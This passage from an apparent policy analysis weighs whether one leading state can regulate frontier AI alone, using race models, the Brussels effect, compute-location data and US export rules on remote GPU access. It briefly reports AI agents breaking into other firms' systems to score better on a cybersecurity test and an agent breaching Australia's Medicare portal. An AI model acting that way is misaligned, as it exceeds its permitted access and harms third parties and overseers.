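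It is sensible to divide the scores only as far as the bodies that can change the rules. Knowing where governance is weak is useful largely because it shows who could strengthen it, which for most purposes means a national government. The United States complicates this because its states can also legislate. A planner whose scenario depends on a conflict between California and the federal government may need to split the American score, while one studying relations between Washington and Beijing probably does not.

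Countries without frontier developers still need to think about their own rules, but they need not add them to their scenarios as another axis. A British department, for example, could score the United States and China separately in its scenario and treat British rules as the policy to vary.

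## Two views of what happens when only one leader regulates

A planner who scores the United States and China separately can write a scenario in which only one of them has binding rules, but still has to decide how it turns out. One view is that regulating alone defeats itself, because the careful state slows down and the careless one takes the lead. The other is that a leading state can regulate alone and make the world safer. Either view can be right, depending on the rule and the size of the lead.

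### Why lone regulation might defeat itself

The argument is that safety tests, licences and paperwork take time and money, so developers under strict rules make slower progress. Their foreign rivals don't slow down, and the lead passes to the state with weaker rules. Some companies, investors and researchers may move there too. The regulating state then loses its influence over AI, and another country builds the same systems, or more dangerous ones.

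*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) opposes this view but collects many statements of it. OpenAI warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development towards countries with little oversight. Google complained that policymakers had often ignored the harm that misguided rules can do. US Vice President J.D. Vance told the 2025 Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Critics raised the same objection to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which the head of the American developer Anthropic proposed slowing AI development, for example in Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

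Abiri calls the underlying doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. They would therefore postpone or weaken regulation until their country's lead is unassailable.

People can want to protect their country's lead in AI without opposing regulation. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. It says that America and its allies already have a large advantage in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Someone who agrees could still support a rule that sets development back two weeks, but would want a very good reason for one that sets it back a year.

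### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

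A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more the result depends on ability and the less a team gains by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

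The lead matters most when every team knows how capable the others are. If the best team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety s, the second can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most about s − Δ to the second team. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

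s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e and stay ahead, where Δ is its lead. When e = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70 percent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.6 gives 40 percent. This fits what Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, when asked how support for export controls on chips fitted with warnings about racing. Amodei replied that the two were not really opposed, and was concerned about the United States and China being equally matched.

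The formulas also show how the number of teams and their knowledge affect the risk. The table uses e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more information makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the three researchers. Less enmity makes it safer, and with two teams that know everything, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high.

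The model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3. If its government requires 0.5, the rival can win with safety just under 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 70 to about 80 percent, as supporters of the first view would predict. But if the government requires 0.8, the rival can win with safety just under 0.5, and the risk falls to about 50 percent. The rival takes the lead either way, but the strict rule slows the old leader so much that the rival can win while taking more precautions. A binding rule lowers the risk in this version only if it requires safety above Δ + Δ/e, which is 0.6 in the example.

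Regulating the team that is behind works much better. If that team has to keep its safety at 0.5, the leader can raise its own to just under 0.8 and still win, so the risk falls to about 20 percent.

These results depend on the rival fearing a disaster as much as the leader does and knowing how safe its own system is. A rival that wrongly believed its system was safe would see no need for extra precautions. The race also lasts only one step, so the regulating state has no time to notice that it is losing and relax its rule.

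### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that takes many rounds. Safe players pay a cost c in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe players avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, s. The players share a market benefit b in each round, and whoever finishes first also gets a much larger prize, B. A player that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out its earnings. In each round, others may also discover a player's unsafe work, and that player then earns nothing from the round.

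Some players always act safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, and Han and colleagues calculate which behaviour becomes most common in a population of 100.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way, so the outcome depends almost entirely on speed. Two unsafe players earn the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but lose it with probability p. Both would be better off safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. However, safe behaviour becomes more common than unsafe behaviour only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a safe player who races an unsafe one gets none of the prize. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

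| Risk of a setback | Best for the players as a group | What most players do | Effect of rules requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | May lower welfare |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raise welfare |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little effect |

When more than two teams compete in each race, the middle range grows and the top range disappears. With many teams, at least one is more likely to cut corners and win.

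In a long race, the final prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more. Most players then choose safety unless the risks of a setback and of discovery are both low. The chance of discovery also matters more than speed. In some conditions, players are more cautious than is best for the group, and taking more risks would raise their average earnings, so the case for regulation can reverse.

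Discovery can happen to any unsafe player, so the model does not represent a rule that applies in only one state, but it does include races between a safe player and an unsafe one. The safe player loses the prize in a short race, as supporters of the first view would expect, but can come out ahead in a long one. With the paper's usual values of b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a 50 percent chance of discovery gives the safe player 1.8 per round and the unsafe player 1.2, before counting setbacks. If the chance is only 10 percent, the safe player gets 0.84 and the unsafe player 2.16. A player that is careful alone can therefore do better than an unsafe rival if the race is long and customers reliably stop using products that turn out to be unsafe.

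The model is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the players' average earnings, so harm to people outside the race counts for little. Their warning that regulation can do damage when risks are low is reasonable for ordinary product failures, but it does not show that a state should accept a 20 percent chance of a global disaster because the developers would gain on average.

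### Why a leader might regulate alone

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for using the spare time that a lead gives a state. He wanted the United States to compete hard for a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it to do more work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

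Rendall and colleagues are sceptical of the plan, which seems to assume that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. It also requires an American government that cares enough about safety to slow down when the time comes, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Finally, they warn of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

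They are more hopeful about sharing what a careful state learns. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share a solution to alignment and to adopt one that another state finds. During the Cold War, for example, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. A rule adopted by only one country could therefore help if it produced better safety methods, even if no other government copied the rule.

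Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment work. But Amodei does not propose that one company or country slow down alone. The plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others and wants governments to require it of its competitors.
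- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A useful compromise between the two views is for a state to require outside evaluators on its own but seek agreement with other states before limiting the rate of progress. Evaluators probably take little of a developer's time, but the state could lose its lead if it limited progress alone.

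Abiri, by contrast, argues that racing without rules is a bad choice even for a state that cares only about its own security. It makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules cause serious delays, and being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

Supporters of racing expect a lead to last because rivals can't easily match the leader's data centres, chips and customers. Abiri replies that capabilities spread within months because training becomes cheaper, developers release their models for others to copy, and researchers change jobs. Chip controls may even push rivals to use their computing power more efficiently.

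This reply implies that a lead is less valuable but also easier to lose. If leads last only a few months, a leader has little time to work on safety, and Aschenbrenner's plan fails. But falling behind also does less harm, because the state can catch up again. A planner could reasonably assume that a lead is long enough to use for safety work, or that it is too brief to be worth protecting, but should not assume both in the same scenario.

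Much of Abiri's evidence on delays comes from other industries. The US drug regulator's median review time for new medicines fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms that began in 1992. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40 percent for firms in a programme that let them test products under supervision. These cases show that better regulation can reduce delays, but not that regulated firms are faster than unregulated ones. Abiri admits that poor rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

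In China, Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, waited about six months for a compulsory security assessment. Once regulators had standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks. If the delay also held up work on the next model, the difference between waiting six months and waiting weeks could decide whether a state with a small lead keeps it.

Abiri's last argument is that the winner of an unregulated race may be less secure. Without checks, its developers could release tools that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or build a system they can't control. Rivals could also steal a model that was rushed out with weak security. But Abiri accepts that forgoing regulation might be rational if even one year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as securing vital infrastructure. The argument depends on how much a state could do with a short lead,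 and nobody knows that.

A rule can also save time by preventing a failure. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause training. The company's AI agents had broken into other firms' systems while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. If a rule delays a developer by two months but removes a 40 percent chance of a five-month halt, the developer loses no time on average. This argument is weaker when a failure would not delay the developer that caused it. For example, a criminal who misuses a model could do enormous damage without delaying the company that built it.

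### How one market's rules spread or leak

A state can also influence foreign developers through its customers. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave this name to the European Union's ability to set global standards through its market, without treaties or threats. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) lists five conditions for it:

- The state has a large market that foreign firms can't afford to lose. Japanese and Korean carmakers adapted to European rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, and the rules had little effect on them.
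- The state has the expertise to regulate and the power to shut out firms that break its rules.
- Its voters and politicians want strict rules. If another large market is stricter, firms will follow that one instead.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move. Consumers stay where they are, but a company can move its money or register its ships under another flag.
- Firms find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different markets.

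If all five conditions hold, firms adopt the strict standard everywhere, even though other governments have not changed their rules. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. Some of those firms then ask their own governments to adopt the same standard, so that competitors at home have to meet it too. If the governments adopt it, the result is the de jure Brussels effect.

The last two conditions matter most for frontier AI. A state could require a safety test before a developer trains a model or before it sells one. A developer can avoid a rule on training by moving its data centres or company abroad, but it can avoid a rule on sales only by giving up the state's customers. The sales rule still spreads to other countries only if the developer uses the safer model everywhere. It could easily switch on a filter for users in one country and leave it off elsewhere. But if a safeguard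 requires changes in training, offering a version without it abroad would mean maintaining a second model.

Controlling access to its market also gives a country limited power over the two leading states' developers. A Chinese developer with almost no American customers is in the same position as the American carmakers were in Europe. A rule on sales does not apply to a model that its developer or government uses only internally.

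Leakage, the opposite outcome, can happen even if no company moves, because foreign rivals may take a regulated company's customers and investors. Governments that fear leakage may weaken their own rules, a process called a race to the bottom. OpenAI has told the British government that companies choose where to train models partly by how clear the rules are and how easy they are to follow. However, Bradford reports that businesses have not moved to "pollution havens" to escape environmental rules on the scale that was feared, with some exceptions.

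A rule can still reduce overall risk despite some leakage. Suppose each training run has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in one state and a 2 percent chance in another. A new law in the first state halves its risk to 0.5 percent but causes some runs to move to the second. Each run that stays lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and each run that moves raises it by 1 point. The law reduces the expected number of accidents as long as fewer than a third of the runs move.

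### A six-month lead

Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B and is considering a rule that B will not copy. If the rule delays A's developers by two months, A stays four months ahead, but if it delays them by eight, B takes the lead by two.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if A leads without the rule, 10 percent if A leads with it, and 30 percent if B leads. The figures are invented, but a gap between the first two fits the argument in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and whether anyone requires them to hold back a model that looks unsafe. If p is the chance that B overtakes A because of the rule, the risk with the rule is

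10(1 − p) + 30p = 10 + 20p percent

This is below 20 percent when p is less than one half. Regulating alone can therefore be worthwhile even with a substantial chance of losing the lead.

Whether the rule lowers the risk can depend on the size of A's lead. If the rule is equally likely to delay A by anything from two to eight months, a six-month lead gives B a one-in-three chance of overtaking, and the risk falls from 20 to about 17 percent. With a three-month lead, B's chance is five in six and the risk rises to about 27 percent. With an eight-month lead, A stays ahead and the risk falls to 10 percent. The range of three to eight months cited earlier for the American lead could therefore support either view.

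B might also overtake A without the rule. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, the risk without regulation is 22 percent, and the rule lowers that risk as long as p is below 60 percent. A fair comparison includes the chance that A loses its lead both with and without regulation.

It is hard to define how many months a rule sets A back. If a rule delays every yearly generation of models by two months, it uses up a six-month lead in three years. But a delay in releasing a model need not delay research, because developers can train the next model while regulators test the last. B may also slow down when A does, if B makes much of its progress by copying A. Abiri quotes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. A rule that delays A by eight months might then let B catch up with A but not overtake it.

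These figures also count only catastrophes. Some people in A would consider it bad for B to lead even if nothing went wrong. If they think B leading safely is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, the rule is worthwhile to them only when p is below about 37 percent. This aversion is similar to enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and evidence about AI cannot determine how large it should be.

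The figures so far include only the risk from the leading state's systems. The next table uses 20, 10 and 30 percent as the risks from each state's own systems when it leads, and adds an independent risk from the state that is behind.

| Danger of a state's systems when it is behind | No rule | Rule, A still leads | Rule, B overtakes | The rule lowers risk if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
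| Half as great as when it leads | 32% | 23.5% | 33.5% | 85% |
| As great as when it leads | 44% | 37% | 37% | Any value |

The total risk is higher, but the case for A's rule is stronger. If B's systems are dangerous even when B is behind, keeping B in second place prevents less harm, while making A's systems safer still helps. In the bottom row, it makes no difference who leads. But A's rule does nothing about B's systems, so A cannot bring the risk there below 30 percent.

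Supporters of the first view could answer that A needs its head start to prepare defences, such as fixing software flaws before B's models can exploit them. In the middle row, B's systems contribute a 15 percent risk while A is six months ahead. If the rule shortened the head start enough to raise that figure above about 24 percent, total risk would go up even though A still led.

The result is very different if B regulates and A does not. A rule that delays B by two months puts it eight months behind, and A's systems are as dangerous as before. If only the leading state's systems matter, the risk stays at 20 percent. If B's systems are half as dangerous when B is behind and the rule halves that danger, the total risk falls from 32 to 26 percent.

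B's rule could still help indirectly. With an eight-month lead, A could adopt a rule that delays it by seven months and still be ahead. In the race model, the leader voluntarily uses its bigger lead to take more precautions. But a real government or company might use the extra time to build more powerful systems instead.

### Where the two views part

The 10 percent figure assumes that A can enforce its rule on the developers who matter. If they can ignore the rule or train elsewhere, A bears the rule's drawbacks but gains little safety. For example, if the rule lowers the risk only from 20 to 19 percent, it is worthwhile only when B's chance of overtaking A is below about 9 percent. The second view therefore depends on the regulating state having real authority over its developers.

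The case for the first view is stronger if the two states are nearly level, because almost any delay could then change who is ahead. Those who think a leader can regulate alone must argue either that the lead is longer or that losing a short one would do little harm.

**Delays from rules.** Whether a leader that regulates alone stays ahead depends on how many months its rules delay it compared with the size of its lead. A two-week inspection and a one-year licensing process could get the same score for strictness but have opposite effects on who leads. The effect also depends on whether a rule delays the development of new models or only their release.

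**Whether rules spread or leak** affects the risk if B leads. If B's developers adopt A's safety standards to keep their customers and that risk falls from 30 to 20 percent, A's rule cannot raise the overall risk, however likely B is to overtake. If careless developers move to B and the risk there rises to 40 percent, A's rule is worthwhile only when B's chance of overtaking is below one third.

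## Which state can bind a frontier developer

A state can regulate effectively on its own only if it has real authority over frontier developers, and several governments can have some authority over the same model. A Californian company might train a model in Abu Dhabi, in a data centre run by a Seattle cloud provider, on chips that another American firm designed and a Taiwanese factory made. Each of these connections lets a government order or block something different.

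A country can be connected to the AI supply chain more strongly through its companies than through its territory, or the reverse. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but production and operations on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four for its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection alone gives a government control.

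### What each connection lets a state do

The state where a developer has its headquarters can give orders to the people who run it. It can require tests before a release, demand documents, fine the company or forbid a training run. Under the nationality principle of international law, a state can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so a developer does not escape its home state's rules by training a model in another country. But the home state's inspectors cannot enter a foreign data centre without the other government's consent.

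The state where a data centre stands has authority under the territorial principle, which covers conduct inside a state's borders. It can refuse a building permit, inspect the site, limit the electricity supply or seize the machines. It could also set conditions on training there, if it can find out what customers are running. The state loses much of this power when training ends, because the developer can copy the finished model to another country.

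A data centre's operator controls who can use the machines and can measure how much computing each customer does. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier proposals for operators to keep records, verify developers' promises about compute and enforce regulations. The operator's home state could require this even in data centres abroad. The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The building's owner may be a different company, perhaps an investment fund that doesn't know what the customers are doing, so the operator is usually more useful to a regulator.

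The state whose companies design the chips can stop their sale, which is a powerful way to prevent a data centre from opening. This does little to influence a data centre that already has its chips, but the state can still threaten to withhold the next generation. Export controls mostly determine who gets chips, not how a developer tests a model, although a government could make safety conditions part of an export licence.

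A state can claim authority on any of these grounds, and several states can claim it over the same data centre. Richardson and colleagues point out that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

### Where the chips are

The most cited figures on where AI supercomputers are located come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers about 500 systems, using public data from company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and records of well-known AI models. Each system had AI chips and at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system when it began operating. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance in the dataset and China 15 percent. Britain, Germany and Japan, once important in supercomputing, had marginal shares.

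The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is still broadly representative, but the dataset probably doesn't cover China well. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and information about Chinese computing is scarce.

A newer estimate relies on customs records instead of public announcements. In October 2026, *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, put 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The method works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most cross a border before installation. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data,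 puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. It also puts China's share at about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the performance, because many of its chips are less powerful.

The 15 percent figure for China's share comes from a sample of large systems operating in March 2025, while the 10 percent figure comes from chip deliveries over several years, so the difference doesn't show that China lost a third of its share. Smuggling also makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

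Satellite images and building permits provide a third check. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered a little over 60 very large sites that were operating or under construction. Only three of the largest 60 were in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). In September, the database covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

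National totals also hide what the chips are good for. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, took a census of the places where the largest cloud companies, American and Chinese, rent out AI chips to the public. They sorted countries into three groups:

- Compute North countries have chips suitable for training models.
- Compute South countries have chips more suitable for running finished models.
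- Compute Desert countries have no public cloud chips for AI at all.

A Compute South government could interrupt an AI service by shutting down a local data centre, but could do little about how the developer trained the model. The census leaves out computers that developers reserve for their own use, so a country's place in it is better evidence of what its companies can rent than of where the largest training runs happen.

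### Who owns, operates and uses them

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. That figure excludes smuggled chips. If they make up a third of China's compute, the Chinese share would be about 7 or 8 percent.

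China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's place in AI, uses the same ownership database but measures the chips' electricity use, which puts China's share at around 11 percent. That is about twice its share of computing power, because China's less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work. Computing power is the better measure for a planner who wants to know how much training a country could do.

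The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train models on them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, other companies own the vast majority of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The database credits rented chips to the cloud company, so an analyst who ranked developers by ownership would put two of the most important near the bottom. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of chip use with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which covers five leading developers.

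The landlords and tenants in these examples are all American, so the distinction makes little difference to which government has authority over them. It matters more in other countries. Richardson and colleagues collected data up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. Among AI projects, the figures were 27 and 56 percent. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of all projects and 5 percent of the investment, including their projects inside China.

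Richardson and colleagues use this to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over. They start with an estimate that 54 percent of data centre capacity is on American soil, and assume that American companies operate 48 percent of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

The 76 percent is very approximate. The operator is unknown for 36 percent of the investment, and the calculation counts all of that as beyond American reach. Where the operator is known, American firms have about 75 percent of the investment, and applying that share to everything outside the United States would raise the total to about 89 percent. But the dataset has few Chinese projects. If China had 15 percent of the world's capacity and American firms operated none of it, the original method would give about 69 percent. Making both changes gives about 77 percent, so the original estimate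 may be close only because its two errors roughly offset each other.

Governments that pay for data centres at home to escape foreign control may therefore not succeed. Only 11 percent of the investment in the 775 projects was in those known to be operated by domestic companies. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford University's AI policy institute, HAI, finds that services American companies sell as "sovereign" can increase local control, but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

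Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities built these distinctions into their follow-up to the cloud census. The follow-up, which a Chinese site lists as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and chip suppliers. It covers nine cloud companies with about 70 percent of the global market.

American influence is strongest over chips. All 775 AI projects for which Richardson and colleagues had information used chips designed in the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China has authority over Chinese developers through their headquarters and, in most cases, their data centres, but chips give it no comparable power over foreign developers.

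### Data centres that do not exist yet

The Gulf states look like major AI powers or minor ones depending on whether the figures include planned data centres. Europe 2031 lists 5 gigawatts of announced capacity in the United Arab Emirates and three projects totalling 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. For comparison, Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, needed about 0.3 gigawatts. Europe 2031 warns that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may be more likely to fail than similar ones in the United States or Europe.

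Rankings of countries by computing power can be unreliable. One from the chart-sharing site Voronoi (2025) puts the UAE second in the world, with computing power equal to more than 23 million H100s from only about 188,000 chips. Each chip would need to be as powerful as more than 120 H100s. The total probably includes planned data centres while the number of chips does not. The UAE total is also implausibly large because the July 2026 database implies that the whole world had the equivalent of about 44 million H100s a year later.

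Other sources mix what exists with what is planned less obviously. The 775 projects include planned ones, and 12 percent had suffered a serious setback such as a delay, a cancellation or trouble finding customers. The July 2026 list of the largest sites includes some still under construction. Customs records avoid the problem because they cover only chips that already exist. The Federal Reserve handles it well by charting existing and planned AI systems separately and leaving China out of the second chart because too little is known about its plans.

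Announcements are still useful in scenarios. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the recent American partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as a significant new chapter, but also examines what remains uncertain about them. A planner could give the Gulf a small share of compute in a 2027 scenario and a larger share in a 2032 one. Using the larger share today would credit Gulf governments with authority over machines not yet installed.

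### A training run in the Gulf

Suppose an American developer trains a frontier model in the UAE. An Emirati company owns the data centre, an American cloud company operates it, and the chips are American-designed.

| State | Source of its authority | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer's headquarters | Require tests, demand documents, forbid the training or release | Needs Emirati consent to inspect the site |
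| United States | The operator's headquarters | Require records of use, order the operator to cut off a customer | Emirati law may conflict with the order |
| United States | The chip designer | Refuse or attach conditions to an export licence | Has less effect after delivery |
| UAE | The data centre's location and owner | Refuse permits, inspect the site, cut the power, seize the machines | Cannot stop the developer from continuing elsewhere |

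The balance changes during the project, although the United States keeps its authority over the company throughout. Before construction, either government can stop the project, the UAE by refusing a permit and the United States by refusing to license the chips. During training, the UAE can act faster because it controls the building and the electricity. Once the developer has copied the finished model to servers in the United States, the UAE has almost no say over how the developer tests it or when it goes on sale elsewhere.

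The two governments might also give contradictory orders. For example, an Emirati court could demand the operator's records while the US government forbids their release. The operator would probably obey the country where it has most of its staff, money and customers, unless the governments had already agreed what to do. Emirati officials could still prevent any American inspection of the site.

Changing the nationality of one company at a time shows which connection matters most. If the operator is Emirati, the United States loses a source of records but can still question the developer directly. If the developer is Emirati, the United States loses the power to order safety tests and has to rely on the operator and the supply of chips. If the developer is Chinese, China has the authority to order tests, and the main U.S. concern is likely to be whether the developer should have access to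 the chips at all.

The country where a developer is headquartered therefore has the broadest authority to set rules for how the developer builds and tests a model. A country that hosts the chips has strong power to interrupt that work, but one that has only the data centre would struggle to replace the home country's oversight.

### Controlling chips after they leave the country

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that AI chips are unlike missiles because a user can connect to them from anywhere. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that US export controls still generally permitted Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China.

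A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets remote access to GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, wants to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the rule works.

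Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those places, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

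The threshold for significant compute is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, based on the chip's published specifications. The rule combines the compute of data centres that work together as one system. If a Malaysian operator rented a Chinese developer 400 H100s in each of two linked data centres, the total of 800 would exceed the threshold.

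The rule can also apply after the original sale. Suppose the operator bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later offered them to the Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster explains that such a change in use can require a licence, even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original export. Putting American chips inside foreign equipment does not avoid the requirement.

Data centres that already provided significant compute to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". This threat works only if they want more American chips. It would matter little to an operator that could buy everything it needed from Huawei, but Huawei's small output makes that difficult on a large scale.

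The United States has claimed authority over a service that a Malaysian company provides to a Chinese one in Malaysia. It bases this claim on the origin of the chips. Malaysia still has authority over the building and China over the developer, so both could object or pass conflicting rules. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the US government's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged.

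Enforcement will also be difficult because regulators need to know who ultimately controls each customer and how much compute it uses. The smuggling estimates suggest that companies have already evaded the simpler controls on physical shipments on a large scale.

Even if everyone obeys it, the rule only limits a Chinese developer's access to certain chips. It does not require the developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft or report an accident. A planner should not raise China's governance score because the United States has made computing power harder to get. The planner should count that effect in the part of the scenario that covers the American lead, and score American safety rules separately.

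The same rule formally removed a control on the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need in order to copy it. The Biden administration had issued that control in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. The US government has therefore extended its authority over chips in foreign data centres while giving up a control on the models trained with them.

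### When the harmed state is not the host

A model can harm a state that has none of these connections to it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, as Information Age (2026) reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor, but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

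Australia could still claim legal authority. Richardson and colleagues explain that the territorial principle covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects inside a state's borders. An intrusion into a government computer system would be a natural case for it. Australia could investigate, seek penalties or restrict OpenAI's business with Australian customers.

But these powers mostly apply after the damage, and Australia had to discover the breach before it could investigate. It would need help from OpenAI or American authorities to obtain records in the United States or change how the company tests its agents before using them. Australia could have tightened the Medicare portal's security on its own, which might have prevented the breach but would not have protected another country's systems from the same agent.

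A high governance score for Australia would therefore say little about whether an American developer lets an insufficiently tested agent connect to the internet.

### Different weights for different questions

China's weight differs greatly between the hosting figures. The last column shows what its weight would be if an analyst counted only the two leading states.

| Measure | United States | China | China's weight of the two |
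|---|---|---|---|
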